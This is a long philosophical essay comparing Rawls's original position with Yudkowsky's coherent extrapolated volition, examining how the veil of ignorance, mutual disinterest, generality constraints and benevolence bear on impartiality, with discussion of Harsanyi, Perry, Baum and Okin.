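# Where impartiality comes from in Rawls's original position and in coherent extrapolated volition

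## Two hypothetical choices and the idea of impartiality

In moral and political philosophy, a hypothetical choice is a way of working out what people ought to do by asking what certain people would choose under conditions nobody is actually in. The American political philosopher John Rawls used one to work out what makes a society just. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher on artificial intelligence, used another to work out what a machine far more intelligent than any human should do with its power. Both wanted a result that favours nobody. Rawls imagined people who pursue their own ends without knowing which person they are. Yudkowsky started from people's own wishes, imagined them improved, and wanted the machine to act only where the improved wishes of humankind agree.

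### The original position

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published in 1971) describes an imagined situation, the original position, in which the parties choose, together and once and for all, the principles by which their society will assign rights and duties and divide the benefits of cooperation. The parties are rational and equal, and each may make proposals and argue for them. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", so none of them knows their own class, talents, psychology or idea of a good life. They are also mutually disinterested, meaning that each tries to advance their own ends, whatever these are, and takes no interest in anyone else's.

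The principles apply to what Rawls calls the basic structure of society, which is its political constitution and its main economic and social arrangements. His examples include legal protection for freedom of thought, competitive markets and the family. He starts there because these institutions shape what people can expect from life before anyone has had a chance to deserve anything. The basic structure does not include every important institution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* points out that religion falls outside it, since many societies have managed without religion, while none could last without some rules of property or some way of settling disputes.

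Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. One requires equal basic rights and duties. The other allows inequalities of wealth and authority only if they benefit everyone, and in particular the people who have least. The parties would reject utilitarianism, the view that society should maximize total or average well-being, because it can require some people to accept worse lives so that others gain more. Rawls adds that a reader may accept the original position but reject the two principles, or the reverse.

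The agreement in the original position is hypothetical, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that hypothetical agreements bind nobody. If I would have sold you my car last year for a fair price, that doesn't entitle you to take it today. Rawls replies in section 4 of his book that his principles get their force from the conditions on fair argument built into the original position, not from the agreement. People already accept these conditions, or would on reflection. One is that nobody should tailor principles to suit his own case. Imagining the choice helps us work out what the conditions imply. This answers the objection, but the argument has no force for a reader who rejects one of the conditions, as some critics do. One complaint, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the original position leaves out reasons of beneficence, which many people think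 bear on justice.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) asks a different question in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. If engineers could build a superintelligent AI and make it pursue any goal they liked, which goal should they give it? He distrusts the usual answer, a short list of moral principles, because one of the principles might be wrong and the machine would go on enforcing it. He wants to refer the question back to humankind instead.

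Yudkowsky uses the example of a man called Fred to explain why simply asking people what they want is not enough. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what a person would want without mistakes of fact or reasoning, as opposed to what the person asks for, so Fred's volition is box B. Extrapolation means working out a person's volition, and it can go much further than correcting a guess about boxes. It also considers what the person would want if they had thought more and had more of the character they wish to have.

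Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to everybody at once. In Yudkowsky's best-known formula, roughly, the AI should act on what we would wish for if we were better informed, thought faster, were closer to the people we would like to be, and had matured for longer in one another's company. It should do so only where those wishes converge and reinforce each other. This condition is coherence, which means strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that no strong disagreement counters. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, gives two examples. The AI should prevent machines from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that however much they learned, but it should leave pizza toppings alone, because people might never agree about them.

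Yudkowsky calls CEV an initial dynamic, the first procedure the AI runs, which the extrapolated volitions may then rewrite or replace. He was tentative about the details and warned in the same essay that he might drop the idea within a year. He did not drop it, but Arbital now recommends against CEV as the goal of anyone's first advanced AI, because it is too hard to get right. CEV would suit a second AI, after a first with a limited task had removed the immediate danger.

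### Impartiality, particular interests and capture

A choice is impartial when no one's interest counts for more merely because of whose interest it is. A judge who discovers that one of the litigants is her brother should step down, but if she never learns who the litigants are, she cannot favor him for being her brother. Impartiality does not require her to please both sides or to compromise between them, and it does not even require equal treatment. An emergency nurse who treats a heart attack before a sprained ankle is impartial, because she would do the same if the two patients had each other's conditions.

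The idea of an impartial standpoint is much older than Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to David Hume's "judicious spectator", an observer who sets aside his own interests in imagination, and follows it through Adam Smith and Immanuel Kant. Rawls replaced the single person's judgment that his predecessors had described with an agreement among many people.

A particular interest is one that some people hold and others do not, such as that of a person, a class, a faith or a generation. In Rawls's example, a man who knew he was rich might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, but if he knew he was poor, he would most likely propose the opposite. Particular interests need not be selfish. Rawls remarks that the ideals of saints can clash as irreconcilably as any other interests. Arbital gives the example of an AI builder who thinks volcano lairs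 are neat and has the machine give one to everybody. He is generous, but he still imposes his taste on everyone who does not want one.

Capture happens when someone with a particular interest bends a choice procedure to their own advantage, either from inside the procedure or through its design. For example, a familiar rule for two children sharing a cake is that the one who cuts picks last. The cutter's greed makes her cut evenly, since she will be left with the smaller piece. She captures the procedure from inside if she persuades her brother that the smaller slice has more icing. She captures it through its design if she is the elder and gets to write a rule that the elder child picks first.

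Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, makes the same distinction for AI systems that follow the combined values of a society. His examples on the design side are counting only one's allies, asking people loaded questions, and gerrymandering, which means drawing electoral district boundaries to favour one party. Other manipulations are possible once the rules are fixed. The worst is killing people who hold rival values, so that an AI counting everyone alive takes the killers' values to be society's. Baum's term "manipulation" is broader than "capture". It includes teaching ethics, since that also changes what people value, and he regards most such teaching as good.

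### Three places where impartiality can enter

A person who sets up a hypothetical choice has several decisions to make, and can make any of them fairly or unfairly. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the decisions behind any procedure that turns individual views into a group decision under three headings. Standing concerns who is included, measurement how the procedure finds out what they value, and aggregation how it combines the results. With a small change the scheme fits hypothetical choices as well. Impartiality can enter through who counts and with what weight, through what the choosers know and want, and through how their wishes combine. (Baum treats weight as part of aggregation. It sits more naturally with the question of who counts, because leaving a person out is the same as giving that person a weight of zero.)

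The decision about who counts is the easiest to see. Elections leave out children, and Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under fifteen. They also leave out future people, who may far outnumber the living. A vote that is fair in every other way can still ignore these people's interests merely because of whose interests they are.

What the choosers seem to know and want depends heavily on how one tries to find out. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI that watches her drive will conclude that she values speed, but one that asks her how people ought to drive will conclude that she values saving energy. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains. The rates range from minus 6 per cent, at which a future gain is worth more than a present one, to infinity, at which it is worth nothing. Some of that spread reflects real differences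 between the things people were judging, such as money and health, but much of it seems to come from the studies' methods. Whoever designs a hypothetical choice has still more freedom, because they can stipulate what the choosers know.

The combining of wishes can go wrong even when everyone counts equally and everyone's wishes are plain. The standard example goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, and Baum uses it too. Three people rank three options:

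| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

The group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. If they vote on two options first and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order of voting therefore chooses the result, although nobody has lied and nobody has more than one vote.

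Rawls and Yudkowsky rely on different parts of this scheme. Rawls gets impartiality almost entirely from what the choosers know and want. His rich man remains free to pursue his own ends, but he no longer knows that he is rich, so he cannot propose a principle for the rich. How votes are counted and combined then matters very little. Nothing distinguishes one party from another, so an argument that convinces one convinces them all, and Rawls says in section 24 that we may treat the agreement as the choice of a single person picked at random. Giving one of the parties ten votes would make no difference. The question of who counts still arises, though, in the form of whose place in society a party might turn out to occupy.

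Yudkowsky relies on equal weighting and the demand for agreement. Arbital gives every living person's extrapolated volition equal weight, and Yudkowsky holds that the programmers, as ordinary people, deserve no larger vote than anyone else. The AI then acts only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. Rawls limits what the choosers know, but Yudkowsky adds to it. A rich man's extrapolated self would understand taxation far better than he does and would still know that he is rich. Perhaps greater knowledge and longer reflection would stop him favouring his own class. If they did not, only these two safeguards would keep his self-interest from determining the outcome.

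### Limits of the comparison

Rawls's original position produces principles for one society, while CEV gives a machine a goal that covers all of humankind and an open-ended future. Rawls treats the society, for the time being, as a closed system isolated from all others, and he presumes that its members will act justly. He doubts that the same principles would suit private associations or relations between states.

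Rawls's principles are also public, meaning that citizens know them and know that everyone else does. Rawls sees it as an advantage if a principle rests on simple facts and needs no elaborate calculation. Yudkowsky hopes that people living under a CEV would have a short list of rules they could learn, but he does not want the machine to argue with them or show them its reasoning, which he thinks would harm them. This difference affects how well people could detect capture. Rawls's reader can take up the original position at any time by reasoning within its restrictions, and so can check for herself whether someone has tilted a principle. She could not check CEV this way, because it rests on a prediction about what billions of minds would want after changes that none of them has undergone.

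Rawls and Yudkowsky also claim different authority for their results. Rawls designs the original position so that whatever the parties agree to will be just. Yudkowsky denied in 2004 that a CEV would have any moral authority, and described building one as his attempt "not to be a jerk". Arbital goes further than Yudkowsky did, presenting CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence if its builders can reliably align it with such a complicated goal.

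Rawls died in 2002, two years before CEV appeared, and Yudkowsky's essay does not discuss him. Later writers who mention both Rawls and CEV have mostly not compared CEV with the original position. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) likens CEV to Rawls's reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and considered judgments until they fit each other. *Position* (2026) argues for a fixed floor of requirements on AI, such as accuracy and honesty, that even extrapolated wishes could not override. It compares that floor, rather than CEV, with Rawls's primary goods, the things he supposes anyone would want whatever else they want. A comparison of CEV with the original position therefore has to rely mainly on the two original texts.

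## How the veil of ignorance makes mutually disinterested parties impartial

In sections 22 to 25 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls describes parties who each want the best terms available for their own ends and have no wish to help the others. He still expects them to agree on principles that favour nobody, because he restricts what they know and what kinds of principle they may propose.

### Mutual disinterest

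Rawls begins with the conditions under which people need justice, and his account of them follows Hume's. Many people share a territory, and they are similar enough in strength and ability that nobody can dominate the rest. Resources are scarce enough to be worth quarrelling over, but not so scarce that cooperation breaks down. People also have different plans of life, so they make conflicting claims on what they produce together. Without such claims they would not need justice, just as they would not need physical courage if nothing threatened life or limb. An association of saints who shared one ideal would work selflessly for the same end and could settle any question by asking what served it.

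Mutual disinterest builds these conflicting claims into the original position. In section 22 of the revised edition, Rawls writes that the parties are unwilling to have their interests sacrificed to the others. In the first edition, that section also said that they take no interest in each other's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Rawls cut the phrase because critics kept reading it as selfishness. Much the same words remain in section 25 of the revised edition.

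The critics are wrong to read mutual disinterest as egoism. It means that each party pursues only her own ends, whatever those ends are. Rawls distinguishes the interests of a self from interests in oneself. A doctor who wants above all to rid the world of malaria is pursuing an interest of her own but not an interest in herself, whereas someone whose final aims are wealth and prestige does have egoistic ends. On leaving the original position, a party might turn out to be either of these people, or a saint, and might find that she loves others and wants them to flourish. In his later books Rawls compares the parties to trustees. A trustee who gave away part of her client's estate to please another trustee would fail in her duty, and refusing to do so would not make her greedy.

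In Section 25, Rawls excludes rancour and envy as well as affection between the parties, so a party will not accept a loss merely because others lose too. He likens the parties to players who want as many points as possible and do not care what anyone else scores. An envious party might veto an arrangement that made everyone richer because some people would gain more than others. Rawls knows that real people feel envy, but he derives his principles as if they did not, then checks whether a society that followed them would produce enough envy to undermine itself.

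Rawls's main reason for assuming mutual disinterest is that he wants to start from weak premises that ask little of the reader. A theory that presupposed strong ties of affection would have nothing to offer where those ties were absent, which is where people most need principles of justice. In section 40 he adds that if the parties were altruists, the reasoning would show only that the principles suit people whose choices are already limited to altruistic ones. Disinterested parties may have any rational plan of life, so the principles they accept cover everyone with such a plan. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* notes that many commentators find the assumption an unattractively individualistic view of human nature, and replies that Rawls never meant it to mirror human nature. That is right about Rawls's intention, but it leaves open whether benevolent parties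 would choose better.

### What the veil hides and what it leaves

Mutually disinterested people who know who they are will not choose impartially. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with John Locke's social contract. Locke's contractors start with equal political rights, but each knows their own sex, race and wealth. Most of them could rationally give up their political rights to gain the benefits of settled government. So on Locke's account, a monarchy in which only men with enough property may vote can be legitimate. Those with property knew that they had it and could use it to get better terms.

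The veil of ignorance takes this knowledge away. Section 24 divides up the facts as follows.

| What the parties do not know | What the parties do know |
|---|---|
| Their class and social status | That people in their society make conflicting claims under moderate scarcity |
| Their natural abilities, such as intelligence and strength | How politics and economies work |
| Their idea of a good life and their plan for it | How societies hold together |
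| Their own psychology, such as how much they dislike risk | The laws of human psychology |
| Their society's wealth, politics and level of culture | Any other general fact that affects the choice |
| The generation they belong to | |

Rawls's list in section 24 of facts the veil hides does not include race or sex, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list includes both. The veil must hide them because Rawls argues in section 25 that the parties would reject racial and sexual discrimination, and that argument fails if the parties know their race or sex.

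The parties keep their knowledge of general facts because the principles have to work among real human beings. It counts against a principle if the laws of psychology imply that people who grew up under it would never come to want to follow it, even if their institutions respected it perfectly. The parties can only take this into account if they know some psychology. They also know that everyone has a capacity for a sense of justice, so each can rely on the others to keep the agreement.

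The veil hides the state of the parties' society as well as their own place in it, so an unjust society's habits cannot influence the principles by which people are to judge it. A thinner veil would hide only the chooser's identity, and the chooser would weigh everybody's actual desires equally. That is also a kind of impartiality, and many utilitarians prefer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that existing institutions helped to form those desires. In a racially segregated society, many people will want segregation to continue, and the chooser would have to give weight to that desire. Rawls's parties avoid this problem because they never learn what people in their society want.

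### Choosing without knowing one's ends

The more the veil hides from the parties, the harder it is to see how they could prefer anything. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls solves this with primary goods, which include liberty, opportunity, income and wealth. The parties suppose that they will normally do better with more of these goods, whatever their ends are. Some may later find that they do not want much money, perhaps for religious reasons, but they lose little by having asked for it, since nobody will force them to take it. The parties can therefore compare two principles by the share of primary goods each would give to people in different social positions. This lets them choose rationally in the ordinary sense, though it is not enough for them to decide how to live.

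The philosophers Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel object that nobody can choose ethical principles without knowing their final ends or the values of their community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people can choose the background conditions for pursuing their ends without knowing what those ends are. This seems right. The parents of a newborn do not know whether she will want to be a nun or a banker, but they can still prefer that she grow up safe, educated and free to decide. The reply shows that the parties can choose, but not that the list of primary goods serves every way of life equally well.

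The economist Amartya Sen raises a different difficulty, that the parties might find several principles reasonable and be unable to agree on one. If he is right, Rawls has not shown that they would choose his two principles. But this would not mean that the parties are partial, because none of them would be insisting on a principle they favoured.

### Why nobody can bargain

The central argument of section 24 has six steps.

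1. Each party pursues only their own ends, and seeks primary goods as the means to them.
2. No party can pick themselves out, by name or by description, among the people who will live under the principles.
3. So no party can tell which principles would favour them over the others.
4. So no party has any use for tailoring a principle, holding out for better terms or joining a coalition.
5. The parties are equally rational and have the same information, so an argument that convinces one convinces them all.
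6. So one party, chosen at random, can stand for all of them.

For example, suppose a society has three positions and must choose between two rules about the rent from land. The numbers stand for the primary goods each position receives.

| | Owners keep the rent | Everyone shares the rent |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | 100 | 50 |
| Craftsman | 20 | 40 |
| Labourer | 10 | 30 |

If the three people know their positions, the landowner will press for keeping the rent and may threaten to leave his fields idle until the others give way. The craftsman and the labourer can combine against him. Behind the veil, each party sees the same six numbers without knowing which row is theirs. A party who held out would not know what to demand, and two parties who formed a coalition would not know which rule would help them, since either might be the landowner. Rawls imagines a referee who carries proposals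 between the parties and forbids coalitions, then remarks that the referee is superfluous. He admits one exception, saving for later generations, because the parties know that they are contemporaries and could favour their own generation.

The example leaves open which arrangement the parties would choose. A party who wanted the highest average would let the owners keep the rent, because the average is then about 43 instead of 40. A party who wanted the worst position to be as good as possible would share the rent. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar choice behind a veil to defend average utility, and Rawls argues against that conclusion in several later sections. The parties are impartial whichever of them is right, as long as they all treat risk in the same way. This is why the veil must hide their attitudes to risk. If one party knew that he was a gambler and another knew that she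 was cautious, they would prefer different columns and have something to bargain about.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* explains an objection to the fifth step by Gerald Gaus, an American political philosopher. People need a social contract because they judge things by different standards, religious and secular for instance. Gaus argued that Rawls obtains agreement by abstracting these differences away. If the parties resembled real people more closely, they might agree that several contracts were better than none, but would rank those contracts differently.

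Rawls concedes much of this. He admits that without the veil the bargaining would be hopelessly complicated, and that parties with full information who still had to be unanimous could decide only a few rather obvious cases. (Yudkowsky faces this difficulty directly, because he asks for wide agreement among people who know more than they do now.) Parties who know of no differences between them cannot favour one another, so their choice is impartial. Gaus's objection is serious, but it concerns whether we, who know we differ, have reason to accept the parties' choice as ours.

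The sixth step raises the question whether the parties make a contract at all. If one person can do all the reasoning, it is hard to see what the others add. Hampton (1980), in *Contracts and Choices*, argued that no contractual agreement on the two principles occurs in the original position, and that none ought to. She seems to be right about bargaining, since nobody gives anything up in return for a concession. Rawls has other reasons for keeping the word "contract". It suggests that there are many people with separate claims, that the principles must be acceptable to each of them, and that everybody will know what the principles are. He also says that the parties will not enter an agreement they know they could not keep, which a person has to consider when making a commitment but not when merely forming an opinion. Whether or not the agreement is called a contract, the result is impartial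 because the parties' situations are identical, however many parties there are.

### Names, rigged descriptions and egoism

Besides limiting what the parties know, Rawls limits the principles they may consider. Section 23 sets out five formal constraints: a principle must be general, apply universally, be public, put conflicting claims in order and serve as the final court of appeal. Generality bears most directly on particular interests. A general principle contains no proper names and no "rigged definite descriptions". This rules out "Pericles is to have whatever he wants". It also rules out "whoever owns the only vineyard on the north bank is to pay no tax", if the description is meant to pick out one man without naming him.

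Rawls requires the principles to be general because they have to serve as a permanent public charter. People in any generation must be able to understand them without knowing about particular individuals. A general principle may still single somebody out. Locke held that if one person creates another, the one created must obey the creator. Given Locke's beliefs about the world, this gives authority to God alone, but the principle is general because it would apply to any creator. A rigged description, by contrast, is chosen to fit the person it benefits. Rawls admits that philosophers have no satisfactory account of what makes a property general, and he relies on an intuitive sense of it.

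The generality constraint removes two of the three forms of egoism that Rawls considers. One is the principle that everyone must serve my interests, and the other is the free rider's principle that everyone must act justly except me when I choose not to. Both have to refer to a particular person. The third form, general egoism, permits everyone to advance their own interests as they please, and it passes because it mentions nobody in particular. Rawls excludes it by the ordering constraint, because it does not rank competing claims and so leaves force and cunning to decide between them. It remains in the theory as the outcome the parties would be stuck with if they failed to agree.

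The generality condition's ban on names is almost redundant behind the veil, because parties who do not know who they are cannot use a name or a description to tailor a principle to themselves. Generality matters more to readers who try to reason as the parties would, since readers know who they are. Rawls expects them to find it hard to correct for their own inclinations, but they can at least check their proposals for names, pronouns and suspiciously exact descriptions.

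### Sunny birthdays and racial privilege

The generality constraint alone would not exclude a principle that gave privileges to people with red hair, since having red hair is a general property. Rawls says that even together, the five constraints do not exclude any of the traditional conceptions of justice. To see what the veil adds, he considers arbitrary principles that nobody has ever defended.

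Suppose somebody proposes special privileges for people born on a sunny day. No party knows what the weather was like when they were born, so none can tell whether the principle would help them. It might restrict their freedom, and they will not accept such a restriction without a reason. The hidden facts about society matter here as much as the hidden facts about oneself, because parties who knew they lived in Egypt might bet on having been born in sunshine. Rawls allows that people born on sunny days might have happier temperaments, and that a happy temperament might be a qualification for some offices. That would be a reason to look for cheerful candidates, but not to put the weather into the first principles of justice.

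A principle that made basic rights depend on skin colour fails in the same way, because the party who proposed it would not know their own colour or how many people in their society shared it. Rawls concludes that explicitly racist doctrines are irrational from the standpoint of the original position, as well as unjust. He says that racial and sexual discrimination presupposes that some people hold a favoured place in society and are willing to exploit it. Someone who knows that he holds that place may correctly calculate that discrimination benefits him, but the parties cannot make this calculation because they do not know what place they hold.

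### Constraints and characters

Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties reject racial privilege without feeling any concern for the people it would harm. Their characters can't explain this result, because people with the same characters make partial choices without the veil. Rawls's rich man, for example, is equally disinterested with or without it. Better characters would not be enough to make the parties impartial either, since two saints with opposed ideals would each press for principles that advanced their own ideal if they knew which it was. Behind the veil, the saints would choose the same principles as each other and as two ambitious men.

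Rawls later described this as the Reasonable framing the Rational. The parties reason with ordinary prudence, looking for effective means to their ends. The original position is fair because of the limits on their reasoning, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also attributes its reasonableness mainly to these limits rather than to the parties' rationality. For the same reason, Rawls denies that his theory is egoistic. Citizens who live by the principles know their own places in society and could often gain by exploiting them. If they keep to the principles out of a sense of justice, they forgo such gains, which the parties never have to do.

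The limits on the parties' knowledge express Rawls's own moral conviction that nobody should gain or lose in the choice of principles through natural fortune or social circumstances. The parties do not hold this conviction, but Rawls builds it into their situation so that their prudent choices have to respect it. One could fairly object that the impartiality of the result comes from his own assumption, but that assumption alone does not settle how much liberty people should have or how a society should divide its wealth. By asking what prudent people would choose under these limits, Rawls hopes to derive widely disputed principles from a premise that few would reject.

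Hiding race and class behind the veil is widely accepted, because hardly anybody now thinks they should affect the choice of basic rights. Hiding people's ideas of a good life is more controversial, because many believers regard their faith as the most relevant thing they know, not as an accident like being born rich. Rawls hides it because members of other faiths can say the same. If the parties knew their own religions, each could propose to establish theirs, which would put them in the same position as the landowner and the labourer.

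## Whether impartiality needs benevolence

Rawls's parties choose impartially without caring about one another. Many readers suspect that something is missing, since a chooser who cares about everyone seems the obvious way to keep anyone's interests from counting for more than anyone else's. Rawls anticipates this in section 25, replying that mutual disinterest and the veil of ignorance together serve much the same purpose as benevolence, the desire for other people's good for its own sake. A party who may turn out to be a labourer has to consider how labourers will live, whether or not she likes them.

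Rawls also makes a stronger claim, that his pair of assumptions has enormous advantages over benevolence combined with knowledge.

### Perry's alternative

Rawls contrasts his own view with that of Ralph Barton Perry, an American philosopher who published *General Theory of Value* in 1926. As Rawls describes Perry's view, the right action is the one that best advances the aims people would agree on after reflection, if they knew all the circumstances and felt a benevolent concern for one another's interests. Perry thought that one person can order his own desires by prudence, but that a society needs the agreement of people of good will. Rawls objects that Perry never works out what such people would agree on, that the amount of information makes the problem unmanageable, and that Perry doesn't specify how strong the benevolent desires are compared with the others.

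The choice about rent from land shows why the strength of people's benevolence matters. The landowner, craftsman and labourer get 100, 20 and 10 if the owners keep the rent, and 50, 40 and 30 if everyone shares it. Suppose these numbers measure how well each person's life goes, all three know who they are, and each gives the good of the other two some fraction of the weight they give their own.

| Weight given to each other person's good | Landowner prefers | Craftsman and labourer prefer |
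|---|---|---|
| None | Owners keep the rent | Everyone shares the rent |
| Half as much as one's own | Owners keep the rent | Everyone shares the rent |
| As much as one's own | Owners keep the rent | Owners keep the rent |

For the labourer, keeping the rent with the owners is worth 10 plus the weight times 120, and sharing it is worth 30 plus the weight times 90. He and the craftsman both change sides when the weight passes two thirds. Below that point the three disagree, and above it even the labourer votes to keep the rent with the owners, which leaves him poor. Perry's theory gives no result until someone fixes the weight, so this objection of Rawls's is a good one. It would fail if there were a reason to set the weight at one, as an older tradition roughly does.

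### The impartial sympathetic spectator

Hume and Adam Smith, who belong to the older tradition, explained moral judgment through an impartial spectator. In section 30, Rawls begins with a bare version of this spectator, an observer who knows the relevant facts and takes a general point of view. He finds nothing to disagree with in defining a right society as one that such an observer would approve of, since the observer might approve of exactly those societies that satisfy Rawls's two principles.

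The disagreement begins when the spectator is also assumed to be perfectly sympathetic. Rawls reconstructs an argument from that assumption to classical utilitarianism, the view that institutions should maximize total satisfaction.

1. Approval is a special kind of pleasure that a person feels when contemplating how institutions affect people's happiness. (Hume sometimes treats it this way.)
2. This pleasure comes from sympathy, which reproduces other people's satisfactions and pains in the observer.
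3. The spectator has no interests at stake and knows what everyone feels, so she responds to each person in the same way.
4. She imagines herself in each person's place in turn, and the pains she imagines cancel the pleasures.
5. So the strength of her approval matches the net sum of satisfaction, and she approves most strongly of whatever makes that sum largest.

In the rent example she lets the owners keep the rent, because 130 is more than 120.

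Rawls objects that the spectator treats a whole society as if it were one person. Someone who goes to the dentist sensibly accepts one pain to avoid a worse one, because the same person feels both. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, in a passage Rawls quotes, asks why it is not equally rational to choose a similar pain for Jones if nothing else will spare Robinson a toothache. Rawls answers that Jones and Robinson are different people, and Jones gains nothing from Robinson's relief. Sen and Williams (1982) make the same complaint in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, a collection of essays they edited. They write that once a utilitarian has recorded how much utility each person contains, individuals matter no more than individual petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption.

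The sympathetic spectator is impartial in the ordinary sense of the word, although Rawls concludes that utilitarianism mistakes impersonality for impartiality. She leaves the landowner his rent because it does him more good than it would do the others, and she would do the same for the labourer if they changed places. Nobody's interest counts for more merely because of whose it is. Rawls can deny that she is impartial because he defines an impartial judgment as one that follows the principles chosen in the original position, and a utilitarian has no reason to accept that definition. But he is right that she ignores the labourer's own claim, which remains even when somebody else's gain is larger than his loss. Rawls wants to define impartiality from the standpoint of the litigants, who choose the rules for settling their own disputes, so that the judge acts as their agent.

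### When loves conflict

Rawls also doubts that even abundant benevolence could settle questions of justice. He imagines a group in which everyone votes to do whatever everyone else wants. The vote decides nothing, because nobody has proposed anything. A perfect altruist can get what she wants only if somebody else wants something on their own account, so the parties in the original position cannot all be perfect altruists.

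This argument rules out less than it seems to. Perry's people have ordinary wants as well as concern for each other, so they would have something to vote on. The puzzle also depends on defining altruism as wanting whatever other people want. People who wanted one another to be healthy could reach a decision by voting for a clean water supply.

Rawls's argument about conflicting loves is better. Suppose a mother has one kidney to give and two children who each need one. Loving them more will not help her decide which child should have it, and neither will being less selfish, since selfishness is not her problem. Rawls calls love and benevolence second-order notions because a person who has them wants to further a good that the loved person already has. They include no principle for ranking one loved person's good against another's.

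The mother could love both her children completely and still prefer to toss a coin for the kidney. A utilitarian would give it to the child who will benefit more. That may be a sensible rule for kidneys, but it does not follow from loving both children.

Rawls then looks for a kind of benevolence that does not merge people into one, and borrows an idea from Thomas Nagel. A benevolent person imagines that she will split into all the members of society, each with a separate life and separate memories. She will become everybody, so she is not gambling on who she becomes. Rawls admits that it is unclear which principles she would choose, but he finds his own two a more plausible choice than classical utilitarianism. He adds that a love of mankind that respects people's separateness would use the two principles to settle conflicts, and that nothing would have been gained by making the parties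 benevolent.

This conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Rawls has shown that benevolence needs a principle for resolving conflicts, and that adding up satisfactions is not the only candidate. Someone who expected to split into many people might choose Rawls's principles, or she might choose a decent minimum for everyone and the highest average above it, and the example does not show which she would choose.

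### Harsanyi's veil

Nor does the veil of ignorance settle which principle people should adopt, as John Harsanyi's defence of average utility shows. He published it in 1953 and restates it in an essay in the collection edited by Sen and Williams. A millionaire who prefers capitalism to socialism because capitalism made him a millionaire is expressing a personal preference. For his preference to be a moral judgment, he would have to choose as if he had an equal chance of occupying any position in either society. If there are *n* positions, and *U*₁ to *U*ₙ are the utility levels of the people in them, a rational chooser will pick the system with the highest value of

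(*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ) / *n*

In Harsanyi's model, a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone in a society maximizes expected utility, which equals the society's average utility. Harsanyi calls the model a modern restatement of Adam Smith's theory of the spectator. The equal chances correspond to the spectator's impartiality, and the chooser's ability to imagine other people's lives corresponds to sympathy.

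Average and total utility favour the same policy if the number of people is fixed, but they can differ when it changes. Three people with a utility of 60 each have a total of 180, while six people with 40 each have a total of 240. The sympathetic spectator prefers the larger population, but someone who expected to be a member of whichever population existed would prefer the smaller one. Rawls therefore thinks that classical utilitarianism suits perfect altruists, whereas average utility suits a rational person who is pursuing his own prospects and does not mind risk.

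Rawls concedes in section 29 that general principles and limited information are not enough to yield his two principles, so he needs further assumptions about the parties' situation. The parties have no basis for estimating probabilities, because the veil hides even what kinds of society are likely. They can secure a satisfactory minimum by choosing the two principles, and they care little about what they might gain above it. Other principles might leave them in a condition they could hardly accept, such as serfdom. If these assumptions hold, Rawls argues, the parties should choose as if by the maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst possible outcomes.

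Harsanyi calls maximin a highly irrational rule. Rawls agrees that it is a bad guide to most decisions, so they disagree about whether the original position is an exception. Rawls has a strong case when the worst outcome is slavery, but a weaker one when everyone is reasonably comfortable, because the parties would then have less to fear from taking a chance and would probably care more about gains above the minimum than he assumes.

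Harsanyi's result weakens the case for the two principles, but it supports Rawls's claim about benevolence. Neither version of the veil needs a chooser who cares about other people. When the population is fixed, a self-interested chooser behind Harsanyi's veil even picks the same society as the perfectly sympathetic spectator, though this reasoning leads to a principle that Rawls rejects.

Harsanyi has another argument for utilitarianism that uses no veil at all. He assumes that every individual's preferences are rational, that the moral preferences of the person judging are rational too, and that if somebody prefers one arrangement to another and nobody prefers the reverse, the judge sides with that person. He proves that the judge must then rank societies by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

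*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ

All the weights are positive, but they can differ by any amount. The landowner's could be fifty times the labourer's. They become equal only when Harsanyi adds a fourth axiom, that the judge must treat different individuals equally. Harsanyi therefore assumes impartiality here rather than deriving it from benevolence or ignorance.

Good will does seem to enter Harsanyi's theory elsewhere. According to *Human Welfare*, a review of the same collection in the London Review of Books, he requires preferences purged of sadism, envy, resentment and malice. His equal-chance model does not explain this requirement, because a chooser equally likely to be the sadist or the victim would weigh the sadist's pleasure against the victim's pain. The obvious reason for leaving the pleasure out is concern for the victim.

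### Empathy and care

Harsanyi's chooser also needs empathy, because he has to compare how well different people's lives go. He must imagine having their tastes, education and upbringing as well as their circumstances. Otherwise a chooser who hates seafood will underrate the pleasure a fish lover gets from a fish dinner.

Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, argued in 1989 that the original position requires care as well as empathy. *On Susan Moller Okin's "Reason and Feeling in Thinking about Justice"* (Jaggar 2015) sets out Okin's reasons. People who use the original position know their own interests, so their willingness to reason as if they didn't shows that they are already committed to others. They then have to think from each person's position in turn, which takes considerable empathy and a readiness to learn from other people what their lives are like. Okin concluded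 that Rawls's theory has a voice of care and concern at its centre, which he often obscures by presenting the theory as a branch of rational choice.

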